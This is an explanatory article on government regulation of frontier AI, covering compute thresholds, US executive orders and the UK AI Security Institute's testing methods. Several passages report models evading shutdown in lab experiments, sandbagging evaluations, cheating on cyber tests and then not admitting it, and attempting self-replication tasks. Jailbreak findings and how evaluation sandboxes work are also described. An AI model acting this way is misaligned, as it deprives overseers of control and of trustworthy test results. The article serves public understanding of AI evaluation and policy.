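# Government approaches to frontier AI safety: AI safety institutes and the debate over proportionate regulation

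## Frontier AI, its risks and the meaning of proportionate regulation

Since 2023, governments have tried to manage the risks of the most capable AI models with executive orders, testing institutes, transparency laws, binding codes, export controls and voluntary accords. Both supporters and critics of these measures generally say that rules should be proportionate, but they disagree about how large the risk is and how much evidence a government needs before it acts.

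### What makes a model a frontier model

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability yet reached. "General-purpose" means that one model can do many kinds of work, from writing software to answering questions about chemistry. Few organisations can afford to build one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) attributes 91% of the notable models of 2025 to private companies, so rules for frontier models apply to a small number of firms, most of them in the United States and China.

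Which models count as frontier AI changes over time. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), an early proposal for rules, used the term for highly capable models that might be dangerous enough to threaten public safety severely. It said that better defences in society could take a model out of the category, while more efficient training would let developers reach the same dangerous capability with less computation. The paper conceded that binding law would need a much more precise definition than it could yet offer.

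Lawmakers have since set different thresholds. As the law firm Paul, Weiss explains in *EU Commission Publishes Guidelines on General-Purpose AI Obligations*, the European Union's AI Act uses a test of "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and presumes systemic risk above a set amount of training computation. Systemic risk is the Act's term for large-scale harm arising from such models. In the United States, under the Federal Register's text of *Executive Order 14409* (June 2026), the director of the National Security Agency sets a classified threshold of cyber capability, and a model that reaches it becomes a "covered frontier model".

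### Counting computation

A compute threshold is an amount of training computation above which legal duties apply. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as an addition or a multiplication. Lawmakers like the measure because a developer can estimate the computation before training starts, when there is no trained model to test.

The estimate needs two numbers. One is the count of parameters, the adjustable values inside the model. The other is the count of tokens, the words and pieces of words in the training text. For each token the model first makes a forward pass, in which it predicts what comes next, and each parameter costs about two operations, a multiplication and an addition. A backward pass then works out how to adjust the parameters so as to reduce the error, at about twice the cost of the forward pass. Two operations plus four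 make six. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) contains this derivation, and researchers still use the factor, for example in *ScAn-Bench* (2026). So:

training compute in FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Meta trained the largest model in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) with 405 billion parameters on 15.6 trillion tokens, which gives:

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

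This estimate agrees with the figure Meta published. It is nearly four times 10^25, the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk, and a little over a third of 10^26, the level in President Biden's 2023 executive order and in California's 2025 law. On training compute alone, the model therefore meets the EU threshold but neither American one. Meta would have had to train a model of that size on about 41 trillion tokens to exceed the American threshold.

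"Mixture-of-experts" models use only some of their parameters on any one token, which complicates estimates of their training compute. *UberWeb* (2026) counts only the active parameters. Trinity Large, one of the models it compares, has 400 billion parameters but only 13 billion active, so its training on 17 trillion tokens comes to about 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Counting all 400 billion would wrongly give about 4 × 10^25 FLOP and put the model over the European threshold. Critics also argue that training compute is a poor measure of danger, because developers can now make a model more capable by letting it compute for longer on each answer.

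### The dangers governments name

AI-assisted cyberattack, help with biological or chemical weapons, and loss of control over a model recur as concerns in government documents. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) includes all three in its definition of "catastrophic risk". Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes this as a foreseeable and material risk that one incident involving a frontier model could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in property damage. The model might help someone make a weapon, carry out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evade its developer's control.

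The evidence for these dangers is strongest for cyberattacks. Bengio and colleagues reported in February 2026 that criminal groups and state-associated attackers were already using general-purpose AI in their operations. In one competition, an AI agent (a system that plans and acts through software tools with little supervision) found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. The same skill helps attackers exploit flaws and defenders repair them, and Bengio and colleagues left open which side would gain more.

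Concern about biological and chemical weapons rests more on tests. Models can supply expert-level laboratory instructions and details about pathogens. Several developers released models in 2025 with extra safeguards (measures to prevent misuse or keep a model within its limits) because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices build such weapons. It is unclear how much the difficulty of getting the materials still holds novices back.

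Loss of control means that an AI system operates outside anyone's control, with no clear way of regaining it. Using evidence published before December 2025, Bengio and colleagues judged that the systems of that time lacked the capabilities for this but were improving in relevant ones, such as working autonomously. By July 2026, the United Nations panel had found that reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems were lacking and that evidence of agents violating their instructions was accumulating. In laboratory experiments, models had violated safety instructions in order to avoid being shut down.

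### How a capability evaluation works

A capability evaluation is a test of whether a model can do something dangerous. Evaluators usually start from a threat model, an account of who might cause the harm and by what steps, and pick out the steps where AI could help. They then build tasks that represent those steps, such as questions a novice could not answer or a simulated computer network to break into. They try to get the model's best performance by giving it tools and rewording requests. A "red team" of people acting as attackers may search for weaknesses that standard tests don't cover. The evaluators then compare the results with a threshold. Evaluation before public release is called pre-deployment testing.

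When a model succeeds in a well-built test, such as breaking into a simulated network, that is close to proof that it has the capability being tested. Failure shows only that the evaluators did not get the model to succeed with the prompts and time they had, and someone else may find a better prompt a month later. Bengio and colleagues warn that a red team's failure to find risks does not imply that the risks are low, particularly when the team had limited access or resources.

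A positive result on a test for dangerous capabilities can be much stronger evidence than a negative one. Suppose, for illustration, that evaluators think a model is as likely to have a dangerous capability as not. Their test detects the capability 60% of the time when it is present and gives a false alarm 5% of the time when it is absent. A positive result should raise their estimate from 50% to about 92%, but a negative result should lower it only to about 30%, because the test misses the capability 40% of the time.

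Negative results are even weaker evidence when models behave differently under test. Experiments have produced sandbagging, in which a model underperforms in an evaluation compared with other settings. Bengio and colleagues also found that models had become more likely to distinguish tests from real use. Positive results can be misleading too, because a model may have memorised the answers from its training data or found a shortcut through a multiple-choice format. Even a valid high score does not show that an attack would succeed outside the laboratory. According to the United Nations panel, government experts mostly receive the test data that developers choose to share.

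Developers use safety frameworks to decide how to act on test results. A framework is a published set of rules on which capabilities trigger which precautions, built around "if-then" commitments. For example, if a model can meaningfully help a novice make a biological weapon, then the company adds stronger security and monitoring. Twelve companies published or updated such frameworks in 2025, but the thresholds and consequences differ. In the versions that Bengio and colleagues compared, Meta's rules forbade the release of a model with a "high" risk rating, while OpenAI's allowed work on a "High" model to continue with added safeguards and security. Outsiders also had no established way to check a developer's judgement that the remaining risk was acceptable.

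### The range of government tools

Voluntary commitments are the lightest tool available to governments. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 developers promised to publish safety frameworks, and no law punishes a company that breaks such a promise. A government can go further by setting up an AI safety institute, which tests advanced models and researches their risks, usually without power to regulate. This testing depends on access to the models. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology made agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave it access to major models before and after release. *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) notes that these agreements did not provide for public transparency about the testing and did not cover every frontier company.

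A transparency duty is the first tool with legal force. According to the law firm Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53* (2025), SB 53 requires certain developers to publish a safety framework, post a report before releasing a new frontier model, send assessments of catastrophic risk to the state's emergency office, and report critical safety incidents. Each company still decides what level of safety is sufficient, but it has to do so publicly. Brookings' *What Is California's AI Safety Law* presents this as a way to gather the evidence for later regulation without halting the technology's development.

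Binding safety duties govern a company's conduct. *AI models with systemic risks given pointers on how to comply*, a news report, lists the duties of developers of such models in the EU. They must evaluate the models, assess and mitigate risks, carry out adversarial testing, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. Licensing is stricter because a developer may not release a model until the government approves it, so official delay is enough to stop a release. A government can impose a ban without waiting for an application, and the ban can cover a line of research, a type of use or a single product. In 2026 the US government came close to banning a single product when it required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced cyber capabilities.

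The order is only a rough guide to the burden. A "voluntary" request can put heavy pressure on a company that depends on government contracts, and a reporting duty backed by heavy fines may be more burdensome than a licence that officials grant in a week.

### What an executive order can do

American presidents have often acted on AI by executive order, a written directive that needs legal authority but no vote in Congress. According to *Executive Orders* (Richards, 2021), a guide written for Congress, that authority can come from the president's own powers under Article II of the Constitution or from powers that Congress has delegated. In the leading case, from 1952, the Supreme Court held that President Truman had exceeded his authority by seizing the country's steel mills. Courts still use the scheme that Justice Robert Jackson set out in that case, under which presidential power is strongest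 when Congress has authorised the action, uncertain when Congress has said nothing, and weakest when the president acts against the will of Congress.

Without a new statute, a president can direct federal agencies, invite companies into a voluntary scheme and use powers granted by existing statutes. A president cannot create a general licensing system for AI models or spend money that Congress has not appropriated. By its own terms, Executive Order 14409 does not authorise any mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". The Congressional Research Service noted that the order relies on existing funds, which leaves it unclear who will pay for new work such as a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities.

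Executive orders are also easy to undo. President Biden signed one on AI safety on October 30, 2023, and President Trump rescinded it on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office.

### Proportionality, precaution and marginal risk

Proportionality is the principle that a measure should be able to advance a legitimate aim (suitability), that no less restrictive measure would work equally well (necessity), and that its benefit should justify its burden (balance). German courts turned these requirements into a series of legal questions that a judge asks in that order, and the EU's courts and many others now use some form of this test. American courts have no general test of this kind, and in US debates "proportionate" usually means something closer to a favourable comparison of costs and benefits.

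A duty to test every frontier model for help with biological weapons before release is suitable only if tests can find the capability, so the case for it is weaker if models can hide their abilities. The duty is unnecessary if developers would run the same tests and share the results voluntarily. Most of the disagreement, though, is about balance, which depends on the chance of a disaster, and nobody has a good estimate of that chance. Removing a one-in-a-thousand yearly chance of a $100 billion disaster is worth about $100 million a year, while removing a one-in-a-million chance is worth $100,000.

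The precautionary principle is the view that a serious possible harm can justify action before it is proven. The Rio Declaration of 1992 put a mild version into international environmental policy by stating that, where damage could be serious or irreversible, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures. Stronger versions require whoever introduces a technology to show that it is safe, as licensing does. Precaution is compatible with proportionality, and the European Commission has held since 2000 that precautionary measures must be proportionate and that governments should review them as evidence comes in. The principle lowers the amount of evidence needed to begin acting. The developers who added safeguards in 2025 because they could not rule out a danger were following it.

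Marginal risk is the risk a model adds beyond what existing tools and information already allow. A chatbot that repeats a page from a public textbook adds almost none, even if the page is alarming. SB 53 applies this reasoning. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, it exempts risks from information that a public source already offers in substantially the same form. Estimates of marginal risk depend heavily on the baseline. If each developer compares its new model only with the last one on the market, ten small increases can add up to a large one that no single comparison reveals.

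Both sides of the dispute over frontier AI use these concepts. One side thinks the rules match the evidence, which includes documented cyberattacks and models that developers themselves could not confirm were unable to help with weapons, and notes that the duties fall on a few very rich companies. The other side considers the same rules an overreaction to speculative harms, whose costs are certain even though their benefits depend on hypothetical scenarios. Executive Order 14409 also opens with a refusal to stifle innovation through "overly burdensome regulation". Bengio and colleagues say a government caught between these views faces an "evidence dilemma". If it acts too early, it may entrench measures that do not work, and if it waits for conclusive data, it may leave people exposed to serious harm.

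## The Biden executive order of 2023

The US government first tried to manage frontier AI by asking companies for voluntary commitments. On July 21, 2023, President Biden brought Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI to the White House and announced what they had agreed to. According to the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), he was already preparing an executive order. He signed it on October 30 as Executive Order 14110. The order, which lasted less than fifteen months, turned some of the commitments into duties to report to the government.

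### The commitments of July 2023

The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) lists eight commitments by AI companies. The companies promised to have staff and outside experts red-team major new models, testing whether they could help with biological, chemical or radiological weapons, hack systems or self-replicate. They would share information about dangers with one another and with governments, reward outsiders who reported flaws, and protect unreleased model weights, the learned numbers that would let a thief run the model. They also promised to watermark or similarly label AI-generated images and sound, report publicly on each model's abilities and limits, research societal risks such as bias, and work on problems such as cancer and climate change.

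The promises about particular models covered only those more powerful than any then on the market, which excluded GPT-4 and Claude 2. GovAI's *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* pointed out that the text also did not explain how red-team results should affect the decision to release a model. A company could find a serious danger, report it and release the model anyway without clearly violating the commitments.

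Eight more companies signed the commitments in September 2023, and Apple followed in July 2024. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and searched for public evidence, up to the end of 2024, that each of the 16 companies had met each one. The average score was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%. The average for protecting model weights was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero.

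These scores measure what companies disclosed, which may be less than what they did. Companies have good reasons not to publish how they guard their model weights, and some of the signatories largely do not develop models. The study therefore cannot prove that companies broke their promises, but it does show that the public could not check many of them, because the White House had not set up a way to monitor them.

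### What the order required

The Federal Register's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) covered workers' rights, discrimination, privacy and the government's own use of AI as well as frontier models. Its provisions for frontier models, in section 4, concern "dual-use foundation models". Such a model has at least tens of billions of parameters, works across many contexts, and performs well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The order's three examples of such tasks are helping non-experts to make weapons of mass destruction, automating powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. A model that met these criteria fell under the definition even if its developer had added safeguards.

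Biden gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to require developers of these models to report on their training plans, on who held the model weights, and on how they protected the training and the weights from theft or tampering. Developers also had to share the results of red-team tests and describe what they had done in response, but these provisions did not bar them from releasing a model that had done badly. Until the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) wrote guidance on such tests, developers' reports had to include any results on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, influence over real or virtual events, and self-replication.

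The order's reporting requirement initially applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 computational operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences, such as DNA or proteins. The Secretary of Commerce could change these thresholds.

Owners of large computing clusters had to report their location and total power. The trigger was a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second in one data centre with fast internal connections. A cluster of that size, running at its maximum, would reach the model threshold in:

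10^26 ÷ 10^20 = 10^6 seconds, or about 12 days

The cluster would need about 50,000 Nvidia H100 chips at the peak speed given in Morrison Foerster's *The AI Executive Order*. Real clusters run well below their maximum speed, so training would take longer than it would at peak. The order also required the Commerce Department to propose rules under which American cloud companies would report foreign customers who trained large models on their machines.

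NIST had 270 days to write guidelines for red-teaming and for managing the risks of dual-use models. It also had to add material on generative AI to its existing frameworks for AI risk and secure software, and to start work on benchmarks for harmful capabilities. The Department of Energy had to build tools for testing whether models could help create nuclear, biological and chemical threats.

### The dispute over the Defense Production Act

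Biden demanded reports from private companies under the Defense Production Act of 1950, a Korean War law that lets the president direct industry for national defence. Congress designed the law's main powers to compel companies for steel mills and tank factories, according to an analysis in Lawfare. Biden relied on a more modest power in section 705, which lets the president obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise", including for studies of whether American industry can support national defence.

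The Commerce Department explained the connection to defence in the Federal Register (2024). Makers of aircraft, satellites and security software already used AI, and dual-use models could make their products much better. The government therefore needed to know who was building such models, whether they were reliable enough for military use and whether an enemy could sabotage them. It also needed to know about dangerous capabilities so that the defence industry could prepare for adversaries who used them.

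Republicans rejected this argument. In Axios' *GOP digs in on Biden's use of defense powers for AI* (2023), Representative Cathy McMorris Rodgers called Biden's use of the act inconsistent, since he had not used it to speed up environmental permits for semiconductor production. Senator Mike Rounds said in Politico's *Conservatives prepare attack on Biden's AI order* (2024) that there was no national emergency on AI. At a U.S. House of Representatives hearing in March 2024, Representative Nancy Mace called the order "executive overreach and, quite frankly, illegal". The attorneys general of 20 states shared this view. Mace argued that Congress wrote the act for wars and temporary emergencies, whereas AI is permanent, so the new powers would have no natural end.

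Some critics objected only to the order's new obligations on private companies. Chilson (*Chilson Testimony*, 2024), for example, accepted that a president may gather information, urge agencies to apply existing law and manage the government's own use of AI.

Section 705 gave the government a good case for a survey, because the act expressly mentions studies of industry. A permanent duty to report safety tests was harder to justify. If military usefulness is enough to justify such a duty, a president could demand continuous reports from almost any industry that sells to the armed forces. No court had ruled on the question by the time the order ended.

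### What the agencies delivered

On January 26, 2024, two days before its deadline, the Commerce Department sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning dual-use models. The law makes the answers confidential, so outsiders cannot judge how useful they were.

The permanent reporting system remained a proposal. Commerce published a draft rule on September 11, 2024, that would have required companies to notify the department every quarter if they planned, within the next six months, a training run above 10^26 operations or a computing cluster above the reporting threshold. Officials would then have sent questions about security, ownership of the weights and red-team results, which companies would have had 30 days to answer. A company that stopped such work would have had to confirm this for seven more quarters. Commerce left models trained on biological data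 to a separate survey. It asked for comments by October 11 but had not issued a final rule when Biden left office.

In July 2024, NIST published its generative AI additions to the two existing frameworks, but its guidance on the misuse of dual-use models, from the new US AI Safety Institute, was still a draft.

According to Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*, the Biden administration used a compute threshold again in its rule on AI exports, to decide which model weights needed export controls.

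### Are compute thresholds a good filter?

The computer scientist Sara Hooker made the fullest case against the thresholds in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She argued that the relationship between computation and risk is too uncertain, and changes too fast, for a fixed number to work. Neither the American nor the European government had explained why it chose its figure. She also gave many examples of small models that outperform large ones, such as Aya 23, which has 8 billion parameters and easily beats BLOOM, which has 176 billion. On one public leaderboard, the best daily scores of models with at most 13 billion parameters rose from about 39% to 77% in two years. Better data, better training methods and learning from the outputs of a stronger model all raise performance without a matching rise in training computation.

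Hooker also found problems with counting operations. Two models can have the same count even though only one has had safety training. The lower threshold for biology covered xTrimoPGLM, a protein model that exceeded it by a factor of about six but did not seem clearly riskier than earlier models. A developer could avoid that threshold by keeping biological sequences below half of the training data. She recommended a threshold that changes each year with the distribution of new models, and an index that combines several measures of risk.

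Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, agreed that computation is a very crude proxy for risk. More computation tends to reduce a model's prediction error, lower error tends to bring more capability, and more capability tends to bring more risk, but each of these links is loose. They defended computation as a way for regulators to choose which models to examine, because it is easy to calculate, is available before training begins, and can be checked by cloud providers without seeing the model. It is also hard to cheat, because a developer who uses less computation with the same methods gets a weaker model.

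On this view, a threshold should work only as a first filter. Models above it get a closer look, and the results of capability evaluations determine which safeguards they need. Heim and Koessler compared this with American pollution rules, under which a certain concentration of a contaminant triggers a fuller risk assessment. The filter also spares small companies, because training a model large enough to cross it is expensive. They estimated that the computing for a final training run costs about $7 million at 10^25 operations and $70 million at 10^26. They thought Hooker had overlooked the threshold's limited role as a filter, and that Biden's order mostly respected it.

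The strength of Hooker's criticism therefore depends on what happens to models above the threshold. If a law banned every model above 10^26 operations, her examples would be close to decisive. When the only consequence is a report, including a harmless model by mistake does little harm, while missing a dangerous one is more serious because the government may never look at it.

Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective* warns that thresholds give developers one more reason to use less computation. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* replies that the leading language models have consistently been those trained with the most computation, so new dangers would probably appear in them first.

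### Efficiency and reasoning models

Since 2024 it has become easier for a capable model to stay below a threshold, because better algorithms reduce the computation that a given capability requires. If the requirement halved every year, for example, a capability that took 10^26 operations in 2023 would take about 1.25 × 10^25 in 2026, an eighth of the order's limit. Heim and Koessler foresaw this and recommended regular updates. They also noted that more small developers cross the threshold as computation gets cheaper, which is a reason to raise it.

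Reasoning models caused a different problem because they work through many intermediate steps before they answer, which uses extra computation each time. The philosopher Toby Ord argued in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) that this extra computation could make a model below the threshold as powerful as those above it. A government could try to count this computation too, but the total would depend on how each customer used the model, which the developer cannot know in advance. Ord doubted, however, that a model at the level of GPT-4 could make good use of 100,000 times its normal computation.

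Heim and Koessler had recommended counting only the main training run, because later fine-tuning usually added about 1% more computation, and at most about 14%, in the large models they knew of. This reasoning became weaker as developers put more computation into reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that teaches a model to reason. Commerce's draft rule handled this better because its definition of training included fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Neither approach counted the computation a model uses to produce each answer. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) also lists distillation, in which a developer trains a cheaper model on the outputs of a stronger one, as a way to get similar capabilities while staying below the threshold.

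A fixed threshold also catches more models over time. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gives a median forecast of 81 models above 10^26 operations by the end of 2028, which could overload regulators and burden developers far from the frontier. The threshold set in 2023 remains useful for finding the companies with the largest training runs, but it can miss some dangerous models and catch many ordinary ones. Matteo Pistillo and Pablo Villalobos, who defend compute thresholds in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025), call them simple but imprecise.

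### The charge of burdening innovation

Opponents said that the order slowed American companies to prevent harms that had not happened. The Mercatus Center, a free-market research group, stressed that concern about "potential risks" and broad societal harms had driven the order. The order's reporting threshold partly supports the claim that these harms lay in the future. The Commerce Department acknowledged in 2024 that all or virtually all models then in use fell below the threshold, so the reports would mainly concern models that did not yet exist.

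Supporters answered that the government was only asking for information. Commerce expected between zero and 15 companies to exceed the thresholds, all of them rich, and estimated the total work at 5,000 hours a year. For 15 companies, that is about 333 hours each, or roughly two months of one employee's time. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell argued that duties to register or report have little downside and help governments gather the evidence that critics demand. They wanted costs and benefits weighed carefully before any rule restricted the use of a model.

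Opponents worried more about risks that Commerce's estimate of the reporting burden left out. Companies would have had to give the government secret test results and details of their security, which a leak could expose. Opponents could also reasonably see reporting as the start of heavier regulation, because the White House had described the 2023 commitments as "only a first step" towards binding obligations. Both concerns were about what might happen later. The direct burden of reporting was small, even if Commerce's estimate was several times too low.

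### Revocation and replacement

The 2024 Republican platform promised to repeal the order, and President Trump revoked it on January 20, 2025, through Executive Order 14148, which cancelled a long list of Biden's orders and actions. The AI order was item (ggg) on that list, according to Counsel Stack's *15 U.S.C. Chapter 119*.

The revocation removed the instructions to agencies but did not automatically undo everything they had done. Three days later, Trump addressed this in Executive Order 14179 (Federal Register, 2025), which directed his advisers on science, on AI and cryptocurrency, and on national security to review all actions agencies had taken under Biden's order. Agencies were to suspend, revise or rescind any that conflicted with the new policy of strengthening American dominance in AI. The advisers also had to write an action plan, which the White House published in July 2025.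 The new order contained no reporting duty for developers and no compute threshold.

Wang and colleagues point out that the voluntary commitments survived because Trump's orders did not cancel them. The companies had said they intended to keep these commitments until regulations on the same issues came into force. In June 2026, Trump returned to some of the tasks in Biden's order with Executive Order 14409, but he asked developers for early access to their models instead of requiring reports.

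## The UK AI Security Institute

The British government had no law governing frontier models at the start of 2023. It hired researchers to test the models and let companies decide whether to cooperate. The team became the AI Security Institute (AISI), which had tested more than 30 frontier models by the end of 2025 but still had no power to give developers orders.

### A light policy and a testing team

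The Conservative government's March 2023 white paper, *A Pro-Innovation Approach to AI Regulation*, proposed regulating AI without a new law or a new regulator. Existing regulators, such as those for medicines and financial services, would apply five principles in their own fields: safety, transparency, fairness, accountability, and a way for people to contest harmful decisions. The government called this proportionate because the rules would depend on how people used a system. An online clothes shop's chatbot, for example, would not face the same rules as a similar chatbot that helps with medical diagnosis.

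This reasoning works less well for a general-purpose model, which has no single use, and no existing regulator was responsible for checking such a model before release. In April 2023 the government partly addressed this by announcing a taskforce on such models, with £100 million in initial funding. The investor Ian Hogarth led the taskforce, which was soon renamed the Frontier AI Taskforce. In November, around the time of the Bletchley summit on AI safety, it became the AI Safety Institute.

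Ministers changed the name to AI Security Institute in February 2025. They wanted more emphasis on crime and national security, and said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Its research changed less than the new name suggests. At the end of 2025 AISI was still studying loss of control, political persuasion and people's emotional dependence on chatbots.

AISI describes itself as a "startup in government". Its early recruits included more than 30 technical staff, including senior people from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. By December 2025 it had the largest testing team of any government-backed AI body, according to the government's announcement *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* (2025). AISI gets access to models through agreements that no British statute obliges developers to make. For example, it has a research memorandum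 with Google DeepMind, and in May 2026 it began working with Microsoft on evaluating dangerous capabilities and testing safeguards.

### How AISI tests a model

A developer gives AISI access to the model through an API, which lets AISI's software send requests to the developer's computers. According to AISI's December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the institute sometimes receives a version before its public release, or one with different safeguards from the public version. AISI often cannot fine-tune the model (train it further on new examples), so its results may understate what someone with fuller access could do.

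The researchers then choose or build tasks. For cyberattacks they use "capture-the-flag" challenges, in which a model must exploit a weakness in a computer system to find a hidden piece of text. They sort these by the human experience each one requires: technical non-expert, apprentice (one to three years in the field), practitioner (three to ten years) or expert (at least ten years). For biology and chemistry they have more than 280 open-ended questions in each subject, and longer tasks in which the model must write full laboratory instructions. AI graders mark those instructions from 1 to 10, and a score below 5 means something essential is missing. AISI checked the grading by having people follow some of the instructions in a laboratory.

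To put the models' scores in context, AISI gave the same questions to specialists, mostly with PhDs, who scored 38% in biology and 48% in chemistry. It then expressed the models' scores relative to these baselines, so when it reported that models beat the biology experts by up to 60%, it meant a top score of about 61% (38% × 1.6).

For longer tasks, the researchers turn the model into an agent by adding a scaffold, software that lets it use tools, keep notes and try again after a mistake. AISI spent two weeks improving one scaffold, which raised a leading model's success rate on a set of cyber tasks by nearly 10 percentage points. The improved scaffold also needed only about 13% as many tokens to reach a 25% success rate. Testers who skip this work can easily underestimate what a model can do.

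Models do not give the same answer every time, so AISI normally runs each task ten times. Three successes give that task a success rate of 0.3. AISI averages the rates over all tasks and estimates the uncertainty of the average as follows:

standard error = standard deviation of the tasks' success rates ÷ √(number of tasks)

If a suite has 100 tasks and the standard deviation is 0.4, the standard error is 0.04, or four percentage points. A model that scores 53% may therefore be no better than one that scores 50%.

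AISI tests safeguards separately. Its specialists pose as attackers and look for "jailbreaks", ways of getting a model to answer requests that its developer trained it to refuse. They record how long an attack takes to develop and whether it works across many kinds of harmful request.

As a last step, AISI reports its results to the developer, which can fix flaws before many people use the model. The public learned little about these results at first. AISI acknowledged in *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* that it had mainly shared them within government and with AI companies.

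### Inspect

AISI runs many of its tests on Inspect, a software framework it released in May 2024 for anyone to use and modify. An evaluation in Inspect has three main parts. The dataset contains the tasks and, usually, the correct answers. The solver is the procedure by which the model attempts a task, and the scorer marks the result.

In a capture-the-flag challenge, the dataset supplies the instructions and the hidden text the model must find. The solver passes the instructions to the model, which replies with a command. Inspect runs the command inside a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment, and returns the output to the model, which issues its next command. This loop continues until the model submits an answer or reaches a time or token limit. The scorer compares the answer with the hidden text. Inspect also keeps a full log, so a researcher can see how the model reached its answer.

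Shared software lets testers swap one model for another without rewriting the test and outsiders repeat each other's work. AISI has also released Inspect Cyber, a version of its framework for building cyber evaluations with agents. It withholds its most sensitive tasks because publishing them could help attackers or let models learn the answers in training. This makes AISI's most alarming results harder for outsiders to check than its tools.

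### The Frontier AI Trends Report

The *Frontier AI Trends Report* combined two years of tests on models released between 2022 and October 2025. In late 2023, the best models completed fewer than 9% of apprentice-level cyber tasks. Two years later they completed about half, and in 2025 AISI tested the first model that could complete any expert-level tasks. The success rate on software tasks that take a person at least an hour rose similarly, from below 5% to above 40%.

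The biology results include one of the more direct measurements of marginal risk. AISI asked people without a scientific background to write a protocol for a virology experiment. Those who used frontier models had 4.7 times the odds of producing a feasible one compared with those who had only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). If 10% of the internet group had succeeded, for example, this would mean a success rate of about 34% in the other group, rather than 47%. A feasible protocol is only one step towards a working experiment, although AISI found in other studies that novices with a model could succeed at hard laboratory tasks.

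To assess the risk of losing control of AI, AISI tested whether models could perform tasks needed to copy themselves across the internet, such as buying computing power. Success rates on simplified versions of these tasks rose from under 5% in early 2023 to over 60% for two models in the summer of 2025. The models did worst at the later stages, such as keeping a copy running. AISI also searched more than 2,700 records of its tests for sandbagging, in which a model does badly on purpose. It found no model reasoning openly about doing this, but warned that its monitoring software could miss sandbagging that left no trace in the model's written reasoning.

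Larger models were more persuasive in political conversations. More reassuringly, people who researched political issues with a chatbot ended up about as well informed as people who used a search engine, though AISI noted that other researchers had found larger effects on misinformation.

AISI found jailbreaks that worked across many harmful requests in every system it tested, but some defences had improved a lot. Between two models released six months apart, the time an expert needed to break the safeguards against biological misuse rose from 10 minutes to more than seven hours. Protection was much weaker in other models and against other kinds of misuse. A model's resistance to attack depended mostly on how much work the company had put into its defences, and very little on the model's general ability. This is some support for regulation, since companies that can build strong safeguards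 do not always do so.

### Faster progress and cheating models

AISI soon had to revise its estimate of the pace in cyber skills. It measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task, in human working time, that the model can complete at a given rate of success. In November 2025 it estimated that this length doubled every eight months. In February 2026 it reduced the estimate to 4.7 months for tasks that models complete 80% of the time. The difference is larger than it may look:

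2^(12 ÷ 8) ≈ 2.8 times longer each year

2^(12 ÷ 4.7) ≈ 5.9 times longer each year

By May 2026, two new models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, were well above even the faster trend. AISI did not know whether they were an isolated jump or the start of a steeper curve. The institute also found that recent models with freely downloadable weights matched the cyber skills of closed models released four to seven months earlier, down from a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. Safeguards on a closed model therefore give defenders a few months before others can run a similar model without safeguards.

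Better models also became harder to test. In July, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reported that AISI had looked for cheating in its cyber tests of five frontier models and found it in every one. Most of the models did not admit to cheating when AISI questioned them, so testers have to read the logs as well as the scores.

### The test of Claude Mythos Preview

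Capture-the-flag challenges test skills one at a time, while a real attack combines dozens of steps across several machines. AISI therefore builds cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model must attack from start to finish. One of them, "The Last Ones", imitates a small company's network and requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours.

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026. AISI reported in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* that the model succeeded on 73% of expert-level challenges. No model had succeeded at that level before April 2025. It was also the first model to finish all 32 steps of The Last Ones, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. On average it completed 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. Each attempt had a budget of 100 million tokens, and the model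 was still improving as it approached that limit.

Three successes in ten attempts show that Mythos Preview could complete the simulated attack, which no earlier model had done, but they are compatible with a true success rate anywhere between about 7% and 65%. The simulated company also had no defenders or defensive software, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access to them, but said it could not tell whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

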